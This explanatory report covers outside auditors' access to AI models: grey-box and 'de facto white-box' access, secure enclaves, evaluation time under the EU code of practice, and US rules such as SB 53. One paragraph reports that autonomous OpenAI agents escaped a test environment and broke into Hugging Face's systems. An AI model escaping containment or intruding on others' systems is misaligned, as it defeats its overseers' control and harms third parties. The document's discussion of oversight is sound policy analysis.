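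*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making companies more restrictive about their data and models, though their own teams may have full access. It also notes that outsiders may observe behaviour in real use that controlled tests do not produce. This is an argument for having both internal and outside testers.

Evaluators can have more access than a public interface gives them without receiving a copy of the weights. With grey-box access, they might see log-probabilities or the responses of individual safety filters. Casper and colleagues describe a broader form, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the company's servers, including gradient-based attacks, but cannot copy the weights. Auditors can also work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, under confidentiality agreements. Companies already use similar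 "clean rooms" during mergers, when a buyer has to examine a competitor's secrets.

Secure enclaves could protect both sides by keeping the model hidden from the auditor and the tests hidden from the company. Brundage and colleagues report a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on any closed model as of January 2026.

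Giving auditors access to a secure room is of little use if they cannot examine the right things there. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

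### What the rules require

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. Companies can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret the minimum as black-box access (in their broad sense of the term) before release, together with the model's written reasoning. They classify white-box access as beyond the state of the art.

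The code is more specific about time. Under it, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. AEF-1, a separate standard for evaluators, calls for "sufficient technical access" for whatever the evaluation covers, which again leaves the depth of access to negotiation.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the European code and NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI call for independent assessors under certain conditions. NIST's framework is voluntary. The paper also found little agreement on how deep the assessors' access should be.

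In the United States, New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, but defines these narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger this duty. Some federal bills would require audits of frontier AI companies, but they were still proposals in late November 2026. Goyal and colleagues wrote that the dispute over how much auditors may see was unresolved.
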